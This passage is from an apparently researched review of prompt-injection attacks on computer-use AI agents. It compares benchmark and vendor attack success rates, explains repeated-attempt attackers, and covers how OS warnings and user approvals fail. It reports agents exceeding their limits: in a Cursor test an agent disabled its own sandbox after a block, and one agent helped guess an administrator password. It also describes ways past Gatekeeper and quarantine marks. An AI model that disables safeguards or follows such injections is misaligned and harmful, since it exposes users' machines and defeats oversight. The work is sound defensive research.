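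The approval rates are stronger evidence than the increases. Judging by the percentages, each comparison used about 33 cases, so some of the increases amount to a single case. The researchers also chose combinations of model and site where attacks had worked relatively poorly, so part of the rise may come from that choice. The agent decided when to ask for permission, so the test doesn't cover prompts that a product shows automatically.

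### Harm from an ordinary request

Ding and colleagues' own benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out causes harm, for example because a document the user wants to forward contains passwords. Most of the tasks don't involve hijacking, because nobody has planted an instruction for the agent. The main exception is a group of 50 tasks with misleading pop-ups.

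Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. Most of the agents caused harm in more than 90% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48.0%. Opus 4.5 caused harm in all three runs of 89 tasks, so its average rate per run was between about 36% and 42%. A language model judged most tasks against a written list of harmful actions for each one, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts.

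These rates measure how often an agent fails to notice that a task is dangerous. An agent that resists every injection could still do badly on OS-Blind, because its tasks usually contain no instructions from an attacker.

### The model or the test?

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried to find out why published rates vary so much. He wrote injections by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers and planted them in browser tasks, such as filling in a leave request. In multi-step tasks, none of 140 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 worked, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate. This excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment; with it included, 2 of 158 attacks worked.

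The table gives the main rates, with two earlier results for comparison.

| Study | Model | Setting | Success rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Starts at the injection; file and system damage, file theft | Script finds the harm in any of three runs | 42.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pop-up on Amazon copy | Three models judge completion; average of three runs | 31.7% |
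| Cao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pop-up on BBC copy | Same | 16.7% |
| Ding and colleagues, rerunning VPI-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer-use cases | Attack succeeds, apparently in any of three runs | 65.3% |
| Ding and colleagues, rerunning OS-Harm | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misuse, injections and mistakes together | Unsafe outcome, apparently in any of three runs | 9.0% |
| Ding and colleagues, OS-Blind | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmless request, mostly no injection | Harm in any of three runs | 73.0% |
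| *Invisible Ink Threats* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vague request; harmless-looking goals | Intention to follow | 75.2% |
| *Invisible Ink Threats* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Same | Same | 90.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Forum only; RedTeamCUA goals | Program confirms the attack and the user's task | 0% |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Browser tasks with hand-written injections | Agent carries out the injected goal | 0 of 140 |

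Some differences clearly come from the model, because they appear when researchers run several models on the same test. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost 39 points apart in II-Bench. In VPI-Bench's Amazon cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 4.4% of attacks, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31.7%. But on the chat service the older model completed slightly more, so neither was safer in both settings.

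The choice of benchmark can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranges from 9.0% to 73.0% across the three benchmarks that Ding and colleagues ran. OS-Harm is not the easiest for every agent to pass, since UI-TARS, a small open model, did worse on it (40.7%) than on VPI-Bench (19.2%). UI-TARS almost never refuses, which raises its rate on OS-Harm's malicious requests, but it often lacks the skill to finish the attacks in VPI-Bench. In Cao and colleagues' trial, it attempted 79% of the Amazon attacks and completed none.

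Ding and colleagues' 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on VPI-Bench doesn't show that safety has declined since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the any-of-three rule applies, the average per run could be as low as 22%, below the older model's 30%. The two teams also used different software and step limits.

The user's task may explain why II-Bench got a higher rate, 75.2%, from the same Claude Sonnet 4.6. In II-Bench, as in the forum example, the user wants the agent to follow instructions from a website, whereas someone filling in a leave request has no reason to want the agent to follow instructions on the page. Saban thinks the high published rates come largely from machine-optimised wording. That may be true of some of the attacks he reviewed, but it can't explain the II-Bench result, because that benchmark used a fixed, human-readable template.

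Saban's other experiment is consistent with this. He put injections in skill files, which coding agents are supposed to follow, and one method worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts. The average success rate across methods was 33.3% for Claude and 66.8% for GPT-5.4. The malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder also relied on agents trusting files that are meant to instruct them.

The user's task doesn't explain the gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash's rates of 0% and 90.5%, since both studies sent the agent to look for instructions. The choice of website doesn't explain it either, because Gemini's rate on II-Bench's forum alone was about 88% with vague requests. The most likely reasons are the attacker's goals and the rule for counting an attack as successful, though the two agents' software may also have differed. Seip and colleagues removed the template's attention-grabbing opening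 from their version of RedTeamCUA because well-trained models used it to spot the injection. II-Bench kept that opening and still got high rates, so models may refuse only when both the request and its style are suspicious. Testing one agent on both sets of goals, with a program checking the results, would settle this.

### Figures for running the attacker's code

II-Bench's download cases are the closest match to running an attacker's code. When the user's request was vague, Gemini 3.5 Flash set out to follow the injection in about 93% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75% and GPT-5.1 in 53%. The average rate over all seven models and both kinds of request was about 62%. This was twice the rate for injections meant to make the agent promote a page, probably because the user in the download cases had already asked the agent to install something.

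Those figures probably overestimate how often an agent would run malware, because they count what an agent intended to do and include genuine packages from official sources that the user didn't need. Claude's figure for specific requests is also unreliable, because the published results for the individual sites don't match the average given beside them.

OS-Blind has 32 malware tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one run in 50.0% of them, and Opus 4.5 in 28.1%. Opus did better partly because it read the code in suspicious email attachments before deciding whether to run them. But in the 13 tasks where the scripts were inside a professional-looking software project, both models trusted the setup notes and ran the scripts without reading them. Sonnet caused harm in ten of these tasks and Opus in nine. Hall and Engelbrecht's attack on Claude Code exploited the same habit.

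None of these figures covers the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. VPI-Bench, II-Bench and OS-Blind also have no separate rate for implants that connect to the attacker's server. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose computer-use scenarios use lightweight web interfaces, so it offers little evidence about such connections either.

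## Success rates when the attacker can try repeatedly

Most of these benchmarks measure how often injections written in advance succeed when each is run once or a few times. A real attacker can revise an injection after seeing it fail and try again. An attacker who does this, whether human or automated, is called an adaptive attacker. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attacker.

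Fixed sets of attacks also become less informative over time, because a model can learn to recognise a well-known template without getting better at resisting a new one. This may have happened with RedTeamCUA's template. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

### What a rate after *k* attempts means

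The usual measure for a persistent attacker is the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt on scenario *i* succeeds independently with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ, and the overall rate is the average of these chances across all scenarios.

The attack success rate after many attempts depends heavily on how *pᵢ* varies between scenarios. If a model has a 5% chance of being hijacked on each attempt in every scenario, the rate is 5% after one attempt and over 99% after 100. If it instead has a 50% chance in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the rate is also 5% after one attempt, but only 10% after 100.

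Real models fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. Its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the success rate with 100 attempts would be about 99%.

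### The public competition

Gray Swan also ran the public competition, whose results came out in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

These rates are per attempt, so they look low compared with benchmarks that count the scenarios broken. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, of which about 60 (0.5%) worked. Those successes broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

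The rate per attempt measures how hard it was to find a working attack, not how well that attack worked once found. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. One participant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could try repeatedly on a private copy of the agent and publish only the version that works.

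In nearly all the scenarios, participants had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and conceal the attack from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment and other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5's replies met the criteria in 23.7% of such cases, so the same calculation suggests that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published success rate. If the action is running malware, the higher figure is the relevant one, because the code has already run by the time the agent mentions it.

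Other rules helped the attackers. They could see the whole conversation up to the injection, and they knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their classifiers, and most of the models ran without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. For these reasons, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* treats the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. That bound doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several turns.

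Only eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. Attacks succeeded 3.13% of the time in these, compared with 4.82% for agents that call tools and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable in computer use, with a rate of 16.2%. Gemini and Opus 4.5 were the only models for which computer use was the weakest setting. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% with tools.

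The eight scenarios used simplified web pages, such as a booking system and a dashboard for content moderators. An attack succeeded if the agent performed a specified action on the screen, such as clicking an element or opening an address. The agent never had to find a downloaded file, start a program or deal with an operating-system warning, so the 3.13% doesn't measure how often agents would run an attacker's code. Some of the coding scenarios did check whether the agent ran a specified shell command, but those agents read text. The competition therefore didn't test whether an agent that sees an injection on the screen would respond by running code on a desktop.

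### Anthropic's desktop tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan develops and improves using the results of earlier attacks and advice from people. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat reported the same figures.

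The rate after 200 attempts is surprisingly low, given the rate after one. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed about 98% of the time within 20 attempts. The chance of failing 200 times in a row would be:

(1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

Yet after 200 attempts, the attacker had still failed at more than a fifth of its goals. The published rates after 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, and Anthropic's later desktop test has 14 scenarios, so 78.6% almost certainly means 11 of 14. The attacker must have succeeded often on some of those 11 goals, and it never succeeded on the other three.

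An attacker might still achieve a goal after 200 failed attempts. If the attempts were independent, 200 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.8% per attempt. They may not have been independent, since an automated attacker can keep trying variations on one bad idea, and a person with a different idea might succeed quickly.

The safeguards reduced the number of goals reached from 11 to eight, a small change in a set of 14. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 17.8% to 9.7%, which is better evidence that they helped. That rate must be an average over many attempts, because 17.8% isn't a multiple of 1/14.

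Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for the desktop test because the original attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking was already 0%. The original attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on the desktop, even after 200 attempts. VentureBeat contrasted the desktop results with a 0% rate for Opus 4.6 in coding environments, and described this as moving "that same attack" to a different system. The difference between those results may have more to do with the stronger attacker than with the environment.

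The results for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking show how a fixed test can mislead. On a desktop, the model seemed almost immune to the original attacker, but a better attacker then reached most of the goals.

Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test attacker had trained against Claude, the agent could always find the injection, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. These are good reasons not to apply the 17.8% rate to an ordinary malicious page, but they are weaker for a patient attacker who can practice on the same product the victim uses.

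### Attacks on the newest models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. Participants in another competition supplied the attacks, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 that worked well across several models. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios, some involving a graphical interface. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

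| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so an attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on that model than with 15 on Opus 5. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on public services that may have had some, so the other models may be easier to hijack without safeguards than these results suggest.

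The benchmark's 15 attempts come from a fixed collection of attacks, and nobody rewrites an attack after it fails on Opus 5. The rates therefore measure how well a model resists attacks that worked on other models. This is a realistic threat, but an attacker who adapted attacks to Opus 5 would probably succeed more often.

By September, Gray Swan had added newer attacks, and Anthropic published a second set of results with its Claude Fable 5.1 model. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The larger collection of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks probably explains much of the rise, but the test conditions had also changed. Anthropic's safety classifiers could now pass some requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8.

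Fable 5.1 had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 1.0% within 15 attempts. Its rate was 4.1% in scenarios with a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and zero with tools. An overall rate can therefore understate the risk of using a model to operate a desktop. The lowest rate outside Anthropic was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the other models were between 24% and 53%.

### Desktop and browser results for Opus 5

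In the July desktop test, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. The table also includes the February figures for Opus 4.6. All the models used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
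| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5's 0.54% amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All the successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with probes, which check what the agent reads for injected instructions. The probes cut the rate to 0.25%, but the attacker still succeeded in that scenario. With Opus 4.8, the attacker succeeded at least once in eight scenarios with the probes on and seven with them off, a difference that is probably due to chance.

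This is a large improvement over Opus 4.6, but 14 scenarios are too few to establish how often a new scenario would be compromised. The exact 95% confidence interval for one in 14 extends up to about 34%. The results also don't include a separate rate for attacks that make the agent run a program.

Some of the improvement may come from attacks that suited older models better. In the coding version of the test, Gray Swan trains Shade on earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on new ones. Anthropic says the desktop attacker trains directly on the test scenarios but doesn't say whether it learned from Opus 5. For some earlier models, Anthropic also reported live attacks by people in a bug bounty that pays for successful attacks. It was still setting up the Opus 5 bounty when it published the July results.

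In February, Shade failed to break Opus 4.6 in any coding scenario, but in July it broke the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40. Either Shade had improved or the newer model was weaker, so the February result was a poor predictor of the July one. Shade broke Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 scenarios in July and in 27 in September. The September runs also allowed requests to pass to Opus 4.8, which could account for part of that increase.

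The 0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July comes from a different test, in which the agent worked in a browser. No attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. The agent ran in Claude Cowork with auto mode on, so one safeguard checked what the agent read and another could block what it tried to do. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

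The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes an important distinction by limiting its headline to browsers. The desktop test didn't include auto mode, so these results don't show whether auto mode would have stopped the attack in the remaining desktop scenario. Even in the browser, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8% of similar scenarios. The attacks in the September version of the browser test came from work on the older Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to the newest models.

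Browser results also depend on how hard the attacker tries. In an earlier Anthropic test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 on its own and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, so its desktop results should be at least close to those of Opus 5. It also refused users' malicious requests less often than the other models compared, which is a separate problem from hijacking.

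OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable success rates for repeated attacks on desktop agents. The recent figures for their models come from Gray Swan's benchmark, as reported by Anthropic. OpenAI's 23% success rate for attacks on Operator came from a fixed set of attacks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

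### Why Opus 4.6 has such different scores

Opus 4.6 has been tested in more of these evaluations than most models, with attack success rates ranging from 0% to 78.6%. Anthropic's figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards.

| Test | Attack | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Fixed template, on tasks where it had often worked before | Tasks | 50% |
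| Xiong and colleagues | Fixed injection, on forum tasks drawn at random | Tasks | 16% |
| Anthropic, browser | Ten attempts per scenario | Scenarios | 2.1% |
| Anthropic, desktop | Original Shade attacker, 200 attempts per goal | Goals | 0% |
| Anthropic, desktop | Stronger Shade attacker, one attempt | Attempts | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, desktop | Stronger Shade attacker, 200 attempts per goal | Goals | 78.6% |

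The 16% and 17.8% success rates are close only by coincidence. Xiong and colleagues used an injection that Opus 4.6 could often detect, but they tested it in tasks where the user had asked the agent to follow advice from a website. Anthropic's attacker had trained against Claude and could search for wording that the model didn't detect.

Liao and colleagues got a higher success rate than Anthropic did for a single attempt, even though their template was fixed, unlike Shade's attacks. Their choice of tasks explains much of the difference. An adaptive attacker would have rewritten the template once Opus 4.6 recognised it, so 50% probably underestimates the success rate on those tasks when the attacker can keep trying.

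The single-attempt success rate roughly applies to an attacker who plants one untested injection and waits for agents to find it. If the attacker tests the injection beforehand, or can keep sending messages to the same agent, the rate after many attempts is a better estimate.

### Who runs the tests

Unlike most academic teams, developers can test a model before release, with and without the safeguards customers will get, and can run thousands of attempts. Many academic teams use a fixed attack template on a few dozen tasks, and a newer model is often available by the time they publish.

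Anthropic chooses which tests to publish and has a commercial interest in how its models compare with others. Its choices haven't always favoured Claude. It replaced the original desktop attacker when that attacker's success rate against Claude fell to 0%, and it published the new attacker's 78.6% success rate. It also retired a benchmark on which Claude models had close to a perfect score. But the public can't inspect the 14 desktop scenarios, so outsiders can't judge how closely they resemble real work.

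The outside tests aren't fully independent either. Gray Swan built Shade, organised the competition and created the benchmark, so most of the evidence on persistent attackers now depends on its methods. It also sells such testing to AI companies. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper about it, and several other developers helped to design the scenarios, though the developers' involvement also gave participants access to current models.

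A mistake in those methods can affect several reports at once. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in runs for earlier system cards: newer Claude models labelled as running without thinking had been using it. The July figures for Opus 5 without thinking are therefore unreliable, but the figures with thinking in the desktop table aren't affected.

Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, but it also makes weaknesses harder to fix. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic discusses a worrying result on an outside benchmark that it couldn't fully investigate because it had no access to the test scenarios or the model's outputs.

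Gray Swan gave the full competition data to the British and American government institutes that test AI, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. It publicly released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, an open model, and none of which worked on a closed model. This keeps attacks that work on closed models away from criminals, but independent researchers can't use the public set to check whether Claude, GPT or Gemini is still vulnerable to attacks that once worked on it.

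## Operating-system warnings and permission prompts

After an agent accepts an attacker's instruction, an operating-system warning or a permission prompt may still appear before the attacker's program runs. Both are meant to let a person judge whether the request makes sense. An agent that controls the mouse can answer some operating-system warnings itself. Permission prompts go to the user, so their value depends on how carefully the user reads them.

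### What each warning expects of the reader

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that checks downloaded apps. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, explains that a downloaded app carries a quarantine mark, which triggers a check of the developer's signature and of notarization, Apple's malware screening. Gatekeeper blocks an app that fails. If the app passes, macOS still asks for confirmation the first time someone opens it, which takes one click. This prompt relies on the person remembering that they downloaded the app and knowing why.

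Getting past a failed Gatekeeper check takes more effort. Users could once override Gatekeeper by right-clicking the app, but macOS Sequoia removed that shortcut and requires them to use the privacy settings instead, according to 9to5Mac's *ClickFix malware authors already bypassing Apple's new Terminal paste warning* (2026). The override there also requires the login password, so an agent would need both the password and access to System Settings. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic's product warns users that granting this access lets Claude change system settings, but doesn't prevent them from granting it.

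On Windows, SmartScreen checks the reputation of downloaded programs and warns about ones it doesn't recognise. The warning relies on the person hesitating to run an unfamiliar program. Two clicks normally bypass it without a password, unless an administrator has removed that option.

Windows administrator prompts appear when a program asks for control over the whole system. They depend on the person knowing whether they have just started something that needs it. By default, Windows displays the prompt on a separate screen called the secure desktop, which ordinary programs can't read or click. An agent running as an ordinary program on the same machine therefore shouldn't be able to answer the prompt. But if the agent's software controls a virtual machine from outside, its clicks can arrive as though they came from a physical mouse. In that case the separate screen offers no protection, though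 requiring a password still could.

Apple added a warning about pasting into Terminal in March 2026, with macOS Tahoe 26.4, according to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026). Apple's support page *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the alert is for someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal and has copied a suspicious command from somewhere like a website, email app or chat agent. That person can still choose "Paste Anyway". If macOS detects known malware, it shows a different alert that blocks the command and offers no override.

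The first alert suits a beginner following a scammer's instructions. A developer who uses Terminal every day may never see it, and developers are also among the people most likely to run an agent. Apple doesn't say whether an agent's use of Terminal counts as regular use by the agent's owner.

| Warning | How a person gets past it | What could stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, app passes the checks | One click | Only the agent's judgement or its product's rules |
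| Gatekeeper, app fails the checks | System Settings and a password | The password and access to System Settings |
| SmartScreen, unrecognised program | Two clicks | Only the agent's judgement or its product's rules |
| Windows administrator prompt, administrator account | One click | The separate screen |
| Windows administrator prompt, standard account | An administrator's password | The separate screen and the password |
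| Terminal paste alert, suspicious command | One click | Only the agent's judgement or its product's rules |
| Terminal paste alert, known malware | No override | The block itself |

Product rules can matter a great deal for prompts that an agent could otherwise answer with a click. For example, OpenAI bars Codex from approving the Mac's security and privacy prompts.

### Attacks that raise no warning

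Many of the attacks in earlier sections would not have triggered these dialogs. Wardle (2026) notes in *ClickFix* that commands pasted into a terminal can bypass both Gatekeeper and notarization. Programs that an agent downloads with a shell command also often lack the quarantine mark that triggers a Gatekeeper check. The malicious OpenClaw skill removed this mark from the program it installed.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent-testing system with a full macOS desktop, which agents operate through both the screen and shell commands. The paper warns that agents with system-level access can bypass Gatekeeper with the same tools that administrators use for legitimate work. Security software would therefore have difficulty distinguishing a bypass from legitimate work.

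An administrator prompt offers little protection against an implant or infostealer that runs with the user's ordinary permissions, because the program doesn't need administrator rights. The Terminal alert is also limited in scope. By April 2026, 9to5Mac was reporting a campaign that had switched from Terminal to another built-in Mac app that can run scripts. That app displayed its own warning, but the victim could click through it. An agent with a separate shell tool doesn't paste into Terminal, so it presumably wouldn't trigger the alert either.

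A password prompt stops an agent more reliably than a button does, provided the agent doesn't have the password and can't work it out. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behaviour by computer-use agents, describes an agent that helped a user try to guess an administrator password. The user in that test was the attacker, so this wasn't a hijacking, and the researchers had deliberately chosen an easy password. Still, the agent treated the password as a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop. On real Macs, malware has obtained the password by asking the person using the computer to enter it.

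### No measured rate for genuine dialogs

No published test appears to measure how often agents click through real Gatekeeper, SmartScreen or Windows administrator warnings. The main desktop benchmarks run on Ubuntu Linux, which has none of these warnings.

In Rehberger's 2024 test, Claude had to make the downloaded implant executable before Linux would run it. This shows how Claude handled a file permission, not whether it would ignore a warning, because it didn't have to respond to one.

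The closest evidence comes from the 50 pop-up tasks in OS-Blind, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues. Each pop-up interrupts an ordinary task with misleading text that a language model has tailored to that task. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the option that signals trust in any of three runs. By this measure, the attack succeeded in 94% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% against Claude Opus 4.5, and 92% to 100% against the open models. The average success rate per run could be as low as 31% for Sonnet and 15% for Opus.

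Agents may do better with real dialogs than with the fake pop-ups, because a genuine warning discourages the click that the pop-ups encourage. But they may do worse during a hijacking, because attackers can use their page to explain the warning away before it appears. It would be useful to test agents on real Windows and macOS dialogs, with and without an injection. The large gap between Sonnet and Opus suggests that each new model would need its own test.

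### Operator with and without its checks

Operator had two safeguards that involved the user. It asked for confirmation before critical actions, and a detector paused the task when it flagged a possible prompt injection. To measure the safeguards' effect, Liao and colleagues simulated two extreme users on RedTeamCUA.

The inattentive user approved everything, while the careful user stopped the task whenever the detector raised an alarm, or when Operator asked for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal. A confirmation request that concerned only the user's own task didn't stop the attack.

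| Test | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, starting at the injection: attempt rate | 14.1% | 47.8% |
| Full benchmark, starting at the injection: attack success rate | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| 50 selected tasks, starting at the injection: attack success rate | 46% | 94% |
| 50 selected tasks, from the beginning: successful attacks | 5 (10%) | 21 (42%) |

The 7.6% success rate assumes a user who always stops the attack when Operator gives them the chance, and the 30.9% rate assumes one who never does. Real users fall somewhere in between. If a user stops a share *s* of the attacks that Operator flags, a rough estimate of the success rate is:

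30.9% − *s* × 23.3 percentage points

A user who refused half of Operator's requests would bring the attack success rate down to about 19%. If people approved the requests as often as the three non-experts in *Invisible Ink Threats* approved theirs, the rate would be about 24% to 26%. But they might be more careful with Operator, because an alarm about a suspected injection is more worrying than a routine question.

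Even the careful user failed to stop 7.6% of the attacks, because neither safeguard triggered in time. Paying closer attention wouldn't have helped, since Operator didn't prompt the user.

When Operator started the 50 selected tasks from the beginning, the detector stopped 30 and a permission request stopped three. These counts probably understate how many tasks permission requests could stop without the detector, because the detector can react as soon as a malicious page appears, before the agent takes any action that needs approval.

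The safeguards prevented about 16 attacks, since 21 succeeded with the inattentive user and five with the careful one. The other attacks failed even with the inattentive user because Operator ignored the injection in 16 tasks, never reached it in 11 and failed to complete the attack in two.

The careful user's rate on these tasks was 46% when Operator started at the injection but only 10% when it started from the beginning, which is harder to explain. Liao and colleagues attribute differences between the two settings largely to the agents' limited abilities, such as poor navigation, but with the careful user, Operator failed to reach the injection in only four tasks. How the researchers selected these tasks may explain part of the gap.

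### Approval fatigue

A person who has approved dozens of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working with users' files and finds that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the product had approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had turned on a mode that allows everything. Those users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

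In 31 of the reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. It might show a routine-looking request to run a setup script, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. This differs from fatigue because an alert user could make the same mistake. In Hall and Engelbrecht's attack, even reading the setup script wouldn't have revealed the malicious code.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a similar point about approvals in general, that the action a person is judging may not contain the information they need. It cites research in which people rarely noticed when an attacker used a compromised agent to deceive them. In other research it cites, overseeing an agent on the screen helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

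Repeated approval is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A product that asks less often after repeated approvals could therefore relax its controls for the users who are paying the least attention.

Some prompts have the user decide whether to trust a whole project folder, not just a single action. Weizman, of Forever Security, told Help Net Security that a coding assistant is unusable without this approval, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He gave no figures, but his explanation is plausible because refusing means giving up the task.

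Denying a permission request doesn't necessarily end an attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route when the user denies permission. This is useful if the agent can finish the task without the sensitive access, but not if the user objected to what the agent was trying to do.

Forever Security saw something similar in a test of Cursor, in which a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user could approve with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to. A user who approved the command hadn't necessarily agreed to run it without the sandbox. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

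This evidence makes it unlikely that many people behave like the careful user in Liao and colleagues' test throughout a long session, but it doesn't provide a success rate for a tired user. No published study appears to track how people's answers to a desktop agent change as prompts accumulate.

### Automatic checks in place of the user

Asking users for general rules before the agent starts can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies this approach with people who have no professional software background. They write rules in plain language about consequences such as spending money, sending messages or deleting files, and the system applies the rules while the agent works. People can then decide about outcomes they understand without having to interpret a command.

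A model can also approve the actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode and a similar mode in Codex. It doesn't get tired, but an attacker can fool it, as the AI Now Institute's attack on both products showed.

Seip and colleagues give the final decision to fixed rules instead. They wanted to avoid confirmation fatigue, since earlier designs that separated trusted from untrusted content had to ask the user whenever a task depended on something from an untrusted page. Their system, SA-CUA, replaces those questions with a process they call endorsement. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent has to find its name in a forum post:

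1. Before the task starts, a classifier checks that the request is specific enough. It would return a request to follow whatever instructions are on the screen, and the user would have to clarify it.
2. A component that hasn't seen the forum's answer works out what the answer should be, using trusted sources such as the user's request or the acting model's existing knowledge.
3. A second model reads the post and extracts a package name. It can't pass free text to the acting model.
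4. Ordinary code compares the name with the expected answer and releases it only if they match.

The attacker can make the comparison fail, but can't use the post to argue for a different package. SA-CUA also breaks shell commands into parts and checks each part against what the task requires. It refuses any command it can't analyse, and it blocks clicks and typing in untrusted parts of the screen, which would include a fake system dialog in a forum post.

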